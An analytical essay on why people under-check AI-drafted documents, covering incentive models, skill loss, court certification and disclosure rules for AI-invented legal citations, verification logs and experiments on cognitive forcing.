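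Someone who has stopped checking is unlikely to get better information about how reliable the AI is. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes that people who use an AI's answers without verifying them form an overly favourable impression of it. Aerossurance describes a similar mistake by British railway workers in 2015. They had walked back without incident along a line that was open to trains, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch, and had a near miss.

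### Evidence in plain view

Rational inattention is economists' term for leaving information unexamined because examining it isn't worth the effort. This could explain why a lawyer doesn't look up twenty cases. It is a poor explanation for ignoring contrary evidence that is already in front of someone, because doing so saves hardly any effort.

The pilots who followed a false fire message could see their gauges, and the physicians in Vinas's experiments already had the information they needed to override the AI.

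A defender of rational inattention could reply that people don't always take in the information in front of them. The students in the 1999 experiment could see every gauge, but they were also steering. That reply works less well for Vinas's physicians, who had no steering task to divide their attention.

People who ration their attention sensibly should also check more when errors become more common or costly. In Drury and Chi's experiment, circuit-board inspectors looking for a single kind of fault did not do this. They may have been following a habit that happened to work well, rather than weighing costs and benefits each time.

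Each explanation is probably right in some cases. Most checks on a legal memorandum require opening another document, so a lawyer who skips them could be biased, badly informed or saving time, and the finished memorandum would look the same in all three cases.

### What it costs to motivate checking

A rational and well-informed employee may still check too little if someone else bears the loss from a missed error. In 2025, Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described one result, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox. The rarer an AI's errors are, the more an employer has to pay to motivate someone to look for them.

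In the simplest case, an employer can't see how hard a worker checks, and pays W for each correct document on top of any fixed salary. The worker chooses a probability e of catching an error that is there, at an effort cost of e²/2. A document goes out wrong only if the AI makes an error and the worker misses it, so the worker's expected gain is

W[1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2.

As e, the share of errors the worker catches, increases, the worker's expected gain rises at a rate of pW and the effort of checking rises at a rate of e. The worker therefore stops at e = pW, or at e = 1 if pW is greater than 1. To get the worker to catch half of the errors, the employer has to set W at 0.5/p.

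| Error rate (p) | Pay per correct document (W) | Average pay if the worker catches half the errors | Average pay if the worker never checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

The effort costs the worker only 0.125 units in every row, and checking always brings in an extra 0.25. The worker receives the rest of the money for documents that would have been correct anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) find a similar "free-riding effect" in a model of investment work. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which increases what the worker earns beyond the cost of the effort.

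According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational employer might respond by delaying the AI, using it unchecked and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

An employer can prefer a less accurate AI even in the simplest case. Suppose each released error costs the employer 2,000 units. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, paying the worker 10 per correct document is enough to get every error caught, so the total cost is 10 per document. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, full checking would require paying 100 per correct document, so it is cheaper to pay for no checking and lose an average of 20 per document to errors. The more accurate AI therefore costs the employer twice as much, although checking its drafts fully would take only half a unit of the worker's effort. The preference for a worse AI applies only over a limited range, because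 an AI that was wrong less than 0.5% of the time would be cheaper than the one that is wrong 10% of the time, even with no checking.

### Can a cleverer pay scheme solve this?

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove two theorems about what employers can achieve by paying for accuracy. They assume that the employer can't observe effort, can base pay only on chance and on which outputs turn out to be correct, and can't pay less than zero. The worker knows the pay rule, the AI's error rate and how effort affects the chance of catching an error. Each additional unit of effort is at least as burdensome to the worker as the last, and no more effective.

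One theorem assumes that pay depends linearly on the correctness of each output and that the worker cares only about average pay. Under these assumptions, the employer must pay an average of at least C/p per task to keep effort above a given level, where C depends on that level. The table gives an example.

The other theorem covers any rule under which an extra correct output never reduces pay. Such rules include random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. It also allows for workers who dislike risk. The employer then has to pay an average of at least

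μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)),

where μ converts money into its value to the worker and μ⁻¹ converts it back.

Both minimums rise without limit as p approaches zero, but C/p rises much faster. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, C/p rises a hundredfold, while for a worker who doesn't mind risk, C log(1/p) only triples. The more general theorem therefore doesn't rule out schemes that are far cheaper than paying for each correct document.

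One such scheme is a bonus for a perfect batch. Suppose p is 1% and the employer pays 82 units only if all 100 documents in a batch are correct. A worker who doesn't mind risk will again catch half of the errors, but the employer now pays an average of about 0.5 units per document instead of nearly 50. Rarer errors still make checking more expensive to motivate. If p falls to 0.1%, the same level of checking costs about 5 units per document with batches of 100. Batches of 1,000 would bring the cost back to 0.5, but the employer would have to find out whether all 1,000 documents were correct. The worker would also lose the bonus on about 39% of batches despite checking as carefully as the employer wanted.

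Yin and colleagues propose planted errors instead, because the reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than on p. Their experiments used real survey and protein data but simulated the workers' behaviour, so the results don't show how real workers would respond.

### Duty, liability and reputation

Professionals can lose more than a bonus, which changes the result considerably. Suppose the employer in the simplest case pays a fixed 0.375 units per document and fines the worker 0.5/p for each released error, where p is the error rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, the fine is 500, which is enough to make the worker catch half of the errors. The worker then pays the fine once in 2,000 documents on average, or 0.25 per document, and keeps 0.125, which exactly compensates for the effort. The employer spends no more per document than at an error rate of 10%.

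Lawyers who sign court filings already face something like this fine, since they can lose money, clients or their licence, so the paradox fits them less well than it fits a data labeller paid by the item. But a penalty deters carelessness only if someone discovers the error and the person responsible can pay. If p is 1%, the fine has to be 100 when half of released errors come to light, and 1,000 when only 5% do, as might be true of misdescribed cases. A junior lawyer who prepares a brief for someone else's signature, or a doctor whose insurer pays, has less reason to check.

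Liability can also fall on the company that made the AI. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) models how to share liability between a manufacturer, which chooses how accurate to make the AI, and a user who may show automation bias. Making the manufacturer pay gives it more reason to improve the AI but gives the user less reason to check.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Whether this is true depends on what the norm requires. If a doctor cares as much about avoiding harm to patients as about earning a bonus of size m, then in the simplest model the doctor's effort is pm, where p is the probability of an AI error, so effort falls as errors become rarer. But a lawyer who believes that signing a brief means having read the cases it cites has the same reason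 to read them however rare errors are.

Careful checking earns an employee a good reputation only if clients can tell who checks carefully. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, describes Galdin and Silbert's study of an online labour market before and after language models arrived. Written applications had helped predict whether a worker would complete a job successfully, but their predictive power fell to almost nothing. Clients who receive a polished report have a similar problem, because the report doesn't show whether its author could have caught the AI's mistakes.

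Bauer argues that a firm could show that its staff can still catch the AI's mistakes by promising to pay for errors. Such a firm expects to pay less often, so it can afford to promise more. But if a client can prove fault only half of the time, the agreed payment has to be twice the loss to cover it on average, and common-law courts may strike down a payment like that as a penalty. Bauer assumes that American courts would enforce no more than the loss itself. A firm there would have to make fault easier to prove, for instance by keeping records of what its staff checked.

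### Losing the ability to check

An employee also needs the skill to recognise an error, and several models from 2026 predict that a more reliable AI makes this skill harder to keep. In Bauer's model, people build skill by working through cases themselves instead of approving the AI's output, and they learn only when the AI fails. If they work through a share h of cases, they gain skill in proportion to φph and lose it in proportion to γ(1 − h), where φ is the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. Skill stays constant when the two are equal:

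h = γ/(φp + γ).

The less often an AI fails, the larger the share of cases its users need to work through. Bauer estimates that software developers, whose AI fails 30% of the time, need to work through 75% of cases, while radiologists, whose AI fails 10% of the time, need to work through 92%. If the developers' AI improved until it failed only 1% of the time, and they still learned and forgot at the same speeds, their share would rise to about 99% and the AI would save them almost no time.

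This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. A lawyer who reads a correctly cited case still learns some law from it. If people did most of their learning from correct work, the necessary share of work would hardly change as the AI improved.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models how workers maintain the skill to take over when an AI fails. If the AI never works, they have little useful output to learn from, and if it never fails, they get little practice at taking over. When failures are rarer, workers have to do more themselves to maintain their skill. The model assumes that people who are already at least as good as the AI keep their skill without practice, so it predicts no loss of skill among the experts an employer would most want to rely on.

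In this model, working through cases slows an employee's current output but raises their future skill and earning power. An employee who leaves takes that skill to the next employer, so a firm may be unwilling to pay for practice even if its clients would gain from it.

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) show in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* how these losses could outweigh the benefits of AI. In their model, AI help makes any given worker more productive but leads workers to put in less effort, and effort is how they build skill, so more help can lower average productivity in the long run. In a separate version, workers don't lose skill, but the AI sometimes fails. Making the AI more helpful when it works, but no more reliable, can again reduce productivity because workers cut back their effort too far.

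The models show only that such losses are possible under their assumptions. Bauer cites some direct evidence that skills decline, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The endoscopists found an adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the fall, and the paper has since received a correction.

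Aouad and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on later tests of understanding, code reading and debugging, and were not significantly more productive. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand did learn the material. The trial shows that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, which is a concern for junior lawyers, but it didn't measure whether people lose skills they already have. Neither study compared a more reliable AI with a less reliable one, so neither tests the prediction that people lose skill faster when the AI fails less often.

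## Does making verification mandatory work?

When employees have too little reason to check a draft, a court or legislature can require them to. Many courts have done this since 2023, but nobody has shown that their rules reduced errors in filings. Most of the rules also restate a duty that lawyers already had.

### What lawyers already owe

In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, sanctioned two lawyers over briefs with more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact. It adopted a California court's statement that a lawyer should have personally "read and verified" every citation in a filing, whether it came from AI or anywhere else.

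Three weeks later, in *United States v. Farris* (2026), the same court applied the duty to real authorities that a lawyer had misquoted. He had spent six hours editing a first draft from CoCounsel, the AI system built into Westlaw, and still filed three false quotations. Editing doesn't reveal whether a quotation appears in the decision. The court added that he could not leave the supervision of AI work to his staff.

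The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is non-binding ethics guidance, is more flexible. It lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, so a lawyer may sometimes rely on earlier testing. Before filing anything in court, however, lawyers should review the AI's output and correct its errors, including omissions such as a failure to cite controlling authority.

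England's High Court reached a similar position in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers have to check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, whether they did the research themselves or are relying on someone else's. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure their lawyers comply, and warned that it would ask about those measures in future cases.

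### Bans and disclosure

Some American judges have gone further and banned lawyers from using AI to prepare documents. Judges in the Western District of North Carolina ordered lawyers to certify with every brief that AI had not helped to prepare it, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. In Illinois, Judge Sharon Coleman prohibits using AI to "draft memoranda". Ryan Walter objects in National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) that a lawyer could obey Coleman's rule by researching with AI, writing the memorandum by hand and copying in cases the AI invented.

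A ban makes more sense for witness statements. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has proposed that lawyers declare they did not use AI to prepare statements for trial (Legal Futures, *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*). A statement should contain what the witness remembers, in the witness's own words, and no database can show whether a sentence came from the witness or an AI model.

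Other courts allow AI but require lawyers to disclose its use. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) describes a rule in the Northern District of Texas under which a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page. Disclosure can help a judge decide which briefs to check. In *Farris*, the judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

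Disclosure of AI use becomes less informative as more lawyers use AI. Suppose 2% of AI-drafted filings contain an invented case and no other filings do. If a fifth of filings use AI, a disclosed filing is five times as likely as the average filing to contain an invented case. If 95% of filings use AI, a disclosed filing is only about 5% more likely than average to contain one.

Defining what lawyers have to disclose is also hard. A bill before New York's legislature would require a separate affidavit with any court paper drafted with the help of generative AI. Paykin (2026), in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, points out that the bill's definition is broad enough to cover spell-checkers, scanned-text recognition and Google Translate. The bill also sets no penalty for leaving the affidavit out, so it would mostly burden people already careful enough to comply. Canada's Federal Court has a narrower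 rule, which requires a declaration only when AI created or generated content.

### What a certificate covers

The most common AI rule among New York County judges requires lawyers to certify either that they used no AI or that they reviewed its output for accuracy, according to a National Law Review article on the state's courts. Since June 2026, statewide policy under the New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) has been that lawyers should not have to disclose AI use. Judges who want their own rule are encouraged to adopt a model certificate.

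Florida's Supreme Court adopted a single statewide rule in *Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026). It requires everyone who signs a filing to vouch for the authorities in it, and bars local courts from imposing their own disclosure and certification requirements. The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) explains that the British tribunal that hears immigration appeals applies its certificate to each authority separately.

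| Rule | What the signer confirms | Does the signer disclose AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Someone verified every citation to the law or the record | Yes, including the tool and the passages |
| New South Wales, written submissions | The authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant | In effect, because only AI users have to confirm this |
| New York model rule | The signer reviewed the paper, and it contains nothing fabricated | No |
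| Florida | The authorities exist and the filing cites them accurately | No |
| Upper Tribunal | Each authority exists, is at the citation given and supports the point | Not in this statement |

The Upper Tribunal's wording comes closest to the full procedure for verifying a citation. A lawyer could comply with New York's wording by confirming only that the cases are real, although other rules still forbid misdescribing them. None of the five certificates expressly covers whether a case is still good law or whether the filing omits a contrary one.

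English civil courts might not adopt a certificate. The Civil Justice Council provisionally concluded that statements of case, which set out each side's claims, need no new AI rule if they name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. Its working group disagreed about whether legal research software should count as AI. *Farris* is a reason to include it, because the false quotations in that case came from Westlaw's own system. By mid-November 2026, the Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* page still listed only the interim report.

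### When review replaces a warning

In medicine and publishing, some laws let human review replace disclosure. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 2025, requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person. They don't need the label if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

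These exemptions are based on the assumption that review makes the text safe. The doctors in Biro's experiment reviewed every draft and still sent about 15% of their replies with a serious error. Under California's rule, real patients would have received those replies without a label. A label might have led some patients to ask a follow-up question, though it wouldn't have corrected the errors.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

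Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

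The Act lists high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education, policing, migration and justice, and separately covers AI in regulated products, including some medical devices. Drafting documents is not in itself a high-risk use, so a chatbot that writes a law firm's memorandum or a consultant's report would normally fall outside both groups. The list does include systems that help judges research and interpret the law, and systems that public authorities use to assess who qualifies for benefits. A system that only polishes a decision an official has already written may be exempt.

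Article 14 does not yet apply. An amendment that the National Law Review reported in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Even then, awareness will be a weak safeguard, since wrong advice seems to have misled many of the doctors in Pakistan despite their AI training. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act doesn't require a similar check for citations in a draft judgment.

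### Does accountability make people check?

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether holding people accountable reduces automation bias, using a flight task like the one in their 1999 experiment. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Holding students accountable for other things, such as how well they steered, did not have the same effect. Employers who hold staff accountable for how quickly they finish documents therefore shouldn't expect them to check more carefully.

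Accountability may reduce errors but still leave many. In the 1999 experiment, of the events the aid failed to announce, students using it missed about 14 times as many as students without it. Even if accountability had halved their misses, they would still have missed about seven times as many.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Regardless of group, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, so careful pilots may simply have been more likely to say they felt accountable.

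Lawyers are probably more like the pilots than the students. The students had little at stake until the experimenters made them accountable, whereas pilots already answer for their passengers' lives. Lawyers who sign a filing in US federal court already certify, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. One judge quoted in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* presumes that this signature means the filers have read every authority they cite. Requiring lawyers to certify the same thing again may not change much.

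The students also had good reason to expect questions about their work. A lawyer who signs a certificate usually hears nothing more about it unless someone finds an error. If accountability works because people prepare for questions, a certificate that nobody follows up does little to reproduce the conditions Skitka and colleagues tested.

### Have court rules reduced errors?

Cases have continued to accumulate despite the rules. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Walter concludes in the National Law Review that disclosure requirements of all kinds are not working. Some judges have said something similar about fines. Liu and colleagues quote one who found that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

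The judge may be right, but a count of cases can't establish it, and a rule that works could even raise the count. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs a year, 2% contain an invented case, and a quarter of those 200 briefs lead to a written decision. The tracker gains 50 cases. Now suppose a new rule cuts the share with an invented case to 1% and makes judges check citations more closely, so that half of those briefs lead to a decision. If the number of AI-drafted briefs also doubles, the tracker gains 100 cases, which makes the rule look like a failure even though it prevented 200 bad briefs.

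A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin's quarterly total fell just after the New York and Florida rules took effect in June 2026, but better models or cases not yet added to his database could explain the drop. The database also covers other countries, and many of the decisions from that summer concern filings that predate the new rules.

Nobody seems to have published a proper before-and-after comparison of mandatory verification. The Upper Tribunal's first published cases since it changed its forms don't provide one, because both arose before the change, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. Even finding out which judges had rules, and when, would take some work. Paykin cites a Law360 estimate that about 16% of federal district and magistrate judges (well over 100) had issued AI orders by February 2024. Bloomberg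 Government's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI* put the number outside the bankruptcy courts at around 40 in late 2025. Some judges had withdrawn their orders in between, but the two counts may also use different definitions.

Florida offers a reasonable test of mandatory certification, because several of its judicial circuits had certification orders before the statewide rule began on 15 June 2026 and others did not. Researchers could draw random filings from both groups of circuits, before and after that date, and look up every citation. If certification works, errors should have fallen more in the circuits where the requirement was new.

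### The case for a mandate

Without that evidence, the main argument for mandatory certificates is that they add little work. Signing one takes seconds, and lawyers already have to do the checking it describes. Even a small reduction in errors would be worthwhile, because opponents and judges can spend days dealing with a single bad brief.

A lawyer who has signed a certificate also has no excuse for false citations. The Upper Tribunal warns that lawyers who sign its statement in a case with false authorities should ordinarily expect to be referred to a regulator. It adds that supervisors who fail to catch a junior's false citations are likely to be more culpable than lawyers who fail to check their own. This gives supervisors a reason to ask juniors what they have checked.

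Paykin argues that existing rules are enough because courts have used them to punish lawyers in *Mata* and many later cases. Those cases show that courts can punish false citations without a new rule, but in every one of them a lawyer had already filed the error, so they don't show that the existing rules deter lawyers enough.

New certificates may most help people without lawyers, who account for more than half of the American cases in Vaquill's analysis. They aren't bound by professional conduct rules, though Florida's rule does apply to them, and many don't know that AI can invent a case. Having to certify that each authority exists could be their first warning, but it doesn't give them the means to check. Liu and colleagues note that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per query and that free American collections are incomplete, whereas Canada has a free national database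 in which anyone can look up most recent decisions.

### The case against

People can sign a certificate as routinely as they accept a website's terms. At one large American firm, lawyers needed a practice group leader's approval to use AI-generated content. According to Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Will Not Be Tolerated*, the firm still filed invented cases, and one of the lawyers responsible was a practice group co-leader. The judge declined to sanction the firm, partly because it had this policy, which gives other firms a reason to write policies whether or not anyone follows them.

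Mandates can also put the blame on someone who had no real chance to check. In Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware lawyer accepted responsibility for a brief that he said had reached him at the last minute. The judge found that he had broken the conduct rules but fined only the other two lawyers, a leniency that a junior employee might not receive.

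Part of the problem is time. LLRX's example of checking AI research allowed about 19 minutes per citation, so reading the authorities for twenty citations would take more than six hours. An employer who allows one hour and requires a certificate is in effect asking for a false certificate. Under *Ayinde*, the people who run firms and chambers are answerable for their arrangements, but a certificate with only one signature leaves them out.

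### A certificate or a log?

A certificate records that someone accepted a duty. It doesn't show that they opened a source. A verification log is a record of the checking itself, with an entry for each claim. For the lawyer's memorandum on changing shifts, one entry might read:

| Claim | Source | Passage | Finding | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers must give thirty days' notice | 2018 appeal decision, opened in a legal database | Paragraph 41, copied from the decision | Applies only because the contract promised notice; claim corrected | Name, date and draft number |

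The passage is the most useful part, because a lawyer has to find the real decision to copy it. The draft number is also useful. In *Brooks*, the clerk's check was sound, but Claude then rewrote the brief, and a log would have shown that nobody had checked the new version.

A log also makes it easier to audit the checker's work. Suppose four of the twenty entries contain passages that aren't in the cited sources. A partner who looks up five entries at random has a 72% chance of catching at least one of the four. The partner could also spot-check a certified brief, but would have to search for each passage in a decision that might be forty pages long.

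Courts already ask for similar evidence of checking once they suspect a problem. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit ordered the lawyers to supply a copy of every authority from Westlaw or Lexis, highlight the passages they had quoted and explain how they had checked their citations. The lawyers refused and called the order void. A lawyer with a good log could have complied with most of it quickly. With a log, a lawyer who had checked carefully but missed one error could also show that care, which a certificate cannot do because careless lawyers sign the same one.

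Walter proposes making part of this compulsory. Lawyers would file a copy of every case they cite, and the court's software would reject any filing with a copy missing. He argues that an invented case could never pass because it has no text to submit, but the lawyers in *Mata* submitted texts that ChatGPT had written for their invented cases. To catch such fakes, the software would have to fetch each decision from a trusted database and compare the case names. In *Ayinde*, the citation for one invented housing case belonged to a real decision about a charity's business rates, so checking only that the citation existed would not have exposed the fake.

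Filing copies of the cited cases would do little to catch a brief that misdescribes a real case, since the software would find the right case attached. A log does better because someone has to record whether the passage supports the claim, but it has no entry for a claim the draft wrongly omits. The checker would have to record separately what they searched for beyond the draft.

Logs also take time. At a minute per entry, twenty entries would add 20 minutes to the six hours of reading, which is reasonable for a court filing but probably too much for a routine email. Lawyers may also worry that a log would reveal their strategy, though a firm could keep it private unless a judge asked how the firm had checked a filing.

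No experiment seems to have compared logs with certificates. Like certificates, logs can become a formality, as they did for Bainbridge's plant operators. A tired lawyer could paste in twenty passages without thinking about any of them, or an AI could fill in the whole log, including the checker's findings. A log is still better evidence than a certificate, because anyone who doubts an entry can check it against the source.

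## Which working methods help people catch more errors?

A verification log shows that someone checked a claim, but keeping one doesn't make errors easier to notice. Several other methods are meant to. There is fair evidence that people accept fewer wrong suggestions when they have to commit to an answer or a reason first, though they still accept many. Deliberately planting errors for people to find has a stronger theoretical case, but nobody seems to have tested whether it helps people check AI-written documents better.

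### Deciding before seeing the AI's version

Before opening the AI's memorandum on shift changes, a lawyer could spend fifteen minutes listing the points it should cover and the answer they expect. Psychologists call methods like this cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can accept a suggestion.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a similar-tasting replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

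When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the forcing groups. Correct choices rose from 8% to 27% with forcing. But people working without AI got 49% right on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. On a stricter measure, which also counted which replacement people chose, the fall in overreliance could have been due to chance.

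Across all the meals, the forcing groups did no better than the others. The published averages imply that they did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right, although that gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, forcing could lower overall accuracy when the AI is nearly always right. The three versions worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

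In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised GPT-4, either using it from the start or writing down their own answers first. Doctors who started with the AI scored 85% and the others scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher. They averaged 631 seconds per case, against 688 for the others.

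This isn't strong evidence against deciding first. The researchers planted no errors, and deferring to the AI usually helped because it scored 87% alone, while the doctors' first answers scored 75%. Deciding first is more useful when the reviewer knows something that the AI may have got wrong.

The transcripts also suggested that the AI's supposedly independent analysis drew on the answers doctors had pasted in. A lawyer who writes an outline should therefore keep it out of the prompt. Otherwise, the draft may match the outline only because the model was given it.

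Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. For documents, though, an outline can also reveal missing content, a benefit that none of these experiments measured. Spending fifteen minutes on an outline is reasonable for a legal memorandum but far too long for a routine email.

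### Links to the exact passage

Linking each claim to the paragraph that supports it can make errors quicker to find.

An explanation of the AI's reasoning is less useful if the reader still has to do all the checking. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Fok and Weld also argued in 2024 that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. For example, a lawyer checking an AI's claim that thirty days' notice is fair gains little from a paragraph defending the claim, because the lawyer still has to open the case. A link to the relevant passage, such as paragraph 41 of the decision, can save several minutes of reading.

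Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, summarise a study by Kim and colleagues that compared explanations with clickable sources. Explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect answers. With sources, people were more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones.

A link mainly speeds up the second step of verification, finding the words in the source. The lawyer still has to judge whether those words support the claim, and a link that displays only one sentence could hide that the sentence comes from a dissent. A link that opens the whole decision at the quoted passage is safer. The decision also has to come from an independent database. Links can't reveal what the document leaves out.

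An AI can also attach its comments to the exact passages they discuss. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared this with giving suggestions in a chat window. Writers with attached comments edited more selectively and pasted in fewer words, and their revisions were of similar quality. The comparison covered editing habits and revision quality, so it does not show whether attached comments help people catch more factual errors.

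### Marking doubtful passages

Software can also highlight the passages most likely to be wrong. In the QE4PE study, highlights led translators to edit more of the planted errors. According to Welzel and Vincent, a study by Kim and colleagues found that people followed fewer wrong answers when the AI expressed doubt with words such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the phrasing. In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure brought no significant improvement over an explanation alone.

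The danger is that readers will relax about everything else, as the stronger students did in Galletta's experiment with Microsoft Word.

Whether highlighting helps overall depends on what share of the errors it covers. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of the errors in a plain draft. With highlights, the reviewer catches 90% of the errors in highlighted passages but only 20% of those elsewhere. If the highlights cover 70% of the errors, the reviewer catches 69% in total. If they cover 40%, the reviewer catches 48%, slightly fewer than in the plain draft. In this example, highlights help only if they cover more than about 43% of the errors.

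A firm would therefore need to test the marks on its own documents. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models still can't reliably express uncertainty, and a model that confidently misdescribes a case may leave that sentence unmarked.

### Prompts to reflect

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested something close to a verification log. University students wrote a short proposal for analysing data, and GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately flawed. One offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Some students accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

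Among the 129 students in this comparison, having to give reasons cut the acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions was 86% with reasons and 81% without, so the students had become better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. This is encouraging for logs, especially since the students improved even though many of their written reasons were superficial. A log that requires a passage from the source should be harder to fill in without checking. But half of the suggestions were flawed, which is far more than a lawyer would expect from a good model, and students who gave reasons still accepted two in five of the flawed ones.

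There is less evidence that generic questions help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered what-if questions about changing a step, some did both, and the rest did neither. People asked about assumptions overrelied on the AI less than those asked what-if questions, but their difference from people asked no questions could be due to chance. The abstract nevertheless concludes that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively.

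The paper's two analyses also contradict each other. In the simple averages, people asked about assumptions judged the drafts most accurately and those asked what-if questions did worst. In the analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the order of all four groups is reversed, and faulty drafts become easier to judge than sound ones. One analysis may have its scores the wrong way round. If it is the adjusted one, questions about assumptions more than doubled the odds of a correct judgement compared with no questions, but if the adjusted analysis is right as reported, they more than halved those odds. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is poor evidence for either conclusion.

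Welzel and Vincent asked four students to try a different kind of prompt, an editor that showed them, as they typed, how closely their text matched the AI's. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had 47 people write about a short story with and without AI suggestions. When people saw a suggestion, the share of distinct words their text had in common with it rose on average from 9.3% to 10.8%, even though many said they had used it only for direction.

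The students found the display useful for noticing the AI's influence. One tried to lower the bars, while another decided they could rely on the AI more. However, similarity is the wrong measure for catching errors. A lawyer who describes an invented case in their own words will lower the score without removing the case, and an accurate quotation should match exactly. The main experiment couldn't test whether people would catch errors, because its suggestions contained none.

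### Training, warnings and a second reader

Lectures and warnings are easy to give, but there is little sign that they are enough. The doctors in Pakistan had training and the students in the 1999 flight simulation had a warning, but both groups still followed much of the bad advice. Neither experiment had a comparison group that went without the training or warning, so each might have helped a little.

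Adding a second reader takes much more work. Two independent readers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%. But in the search model, one reader who spends twice as long also catches 84%, so a second reader is worth adding only if the two readers notice different things.

Readers often miss the same errors. Suppose a document has equal numbers of easy and hard errors, and each reader catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each reader catches 60% overall, but two readers together catch only 75%, compared with 84% if all the errors were equally hard to catch.

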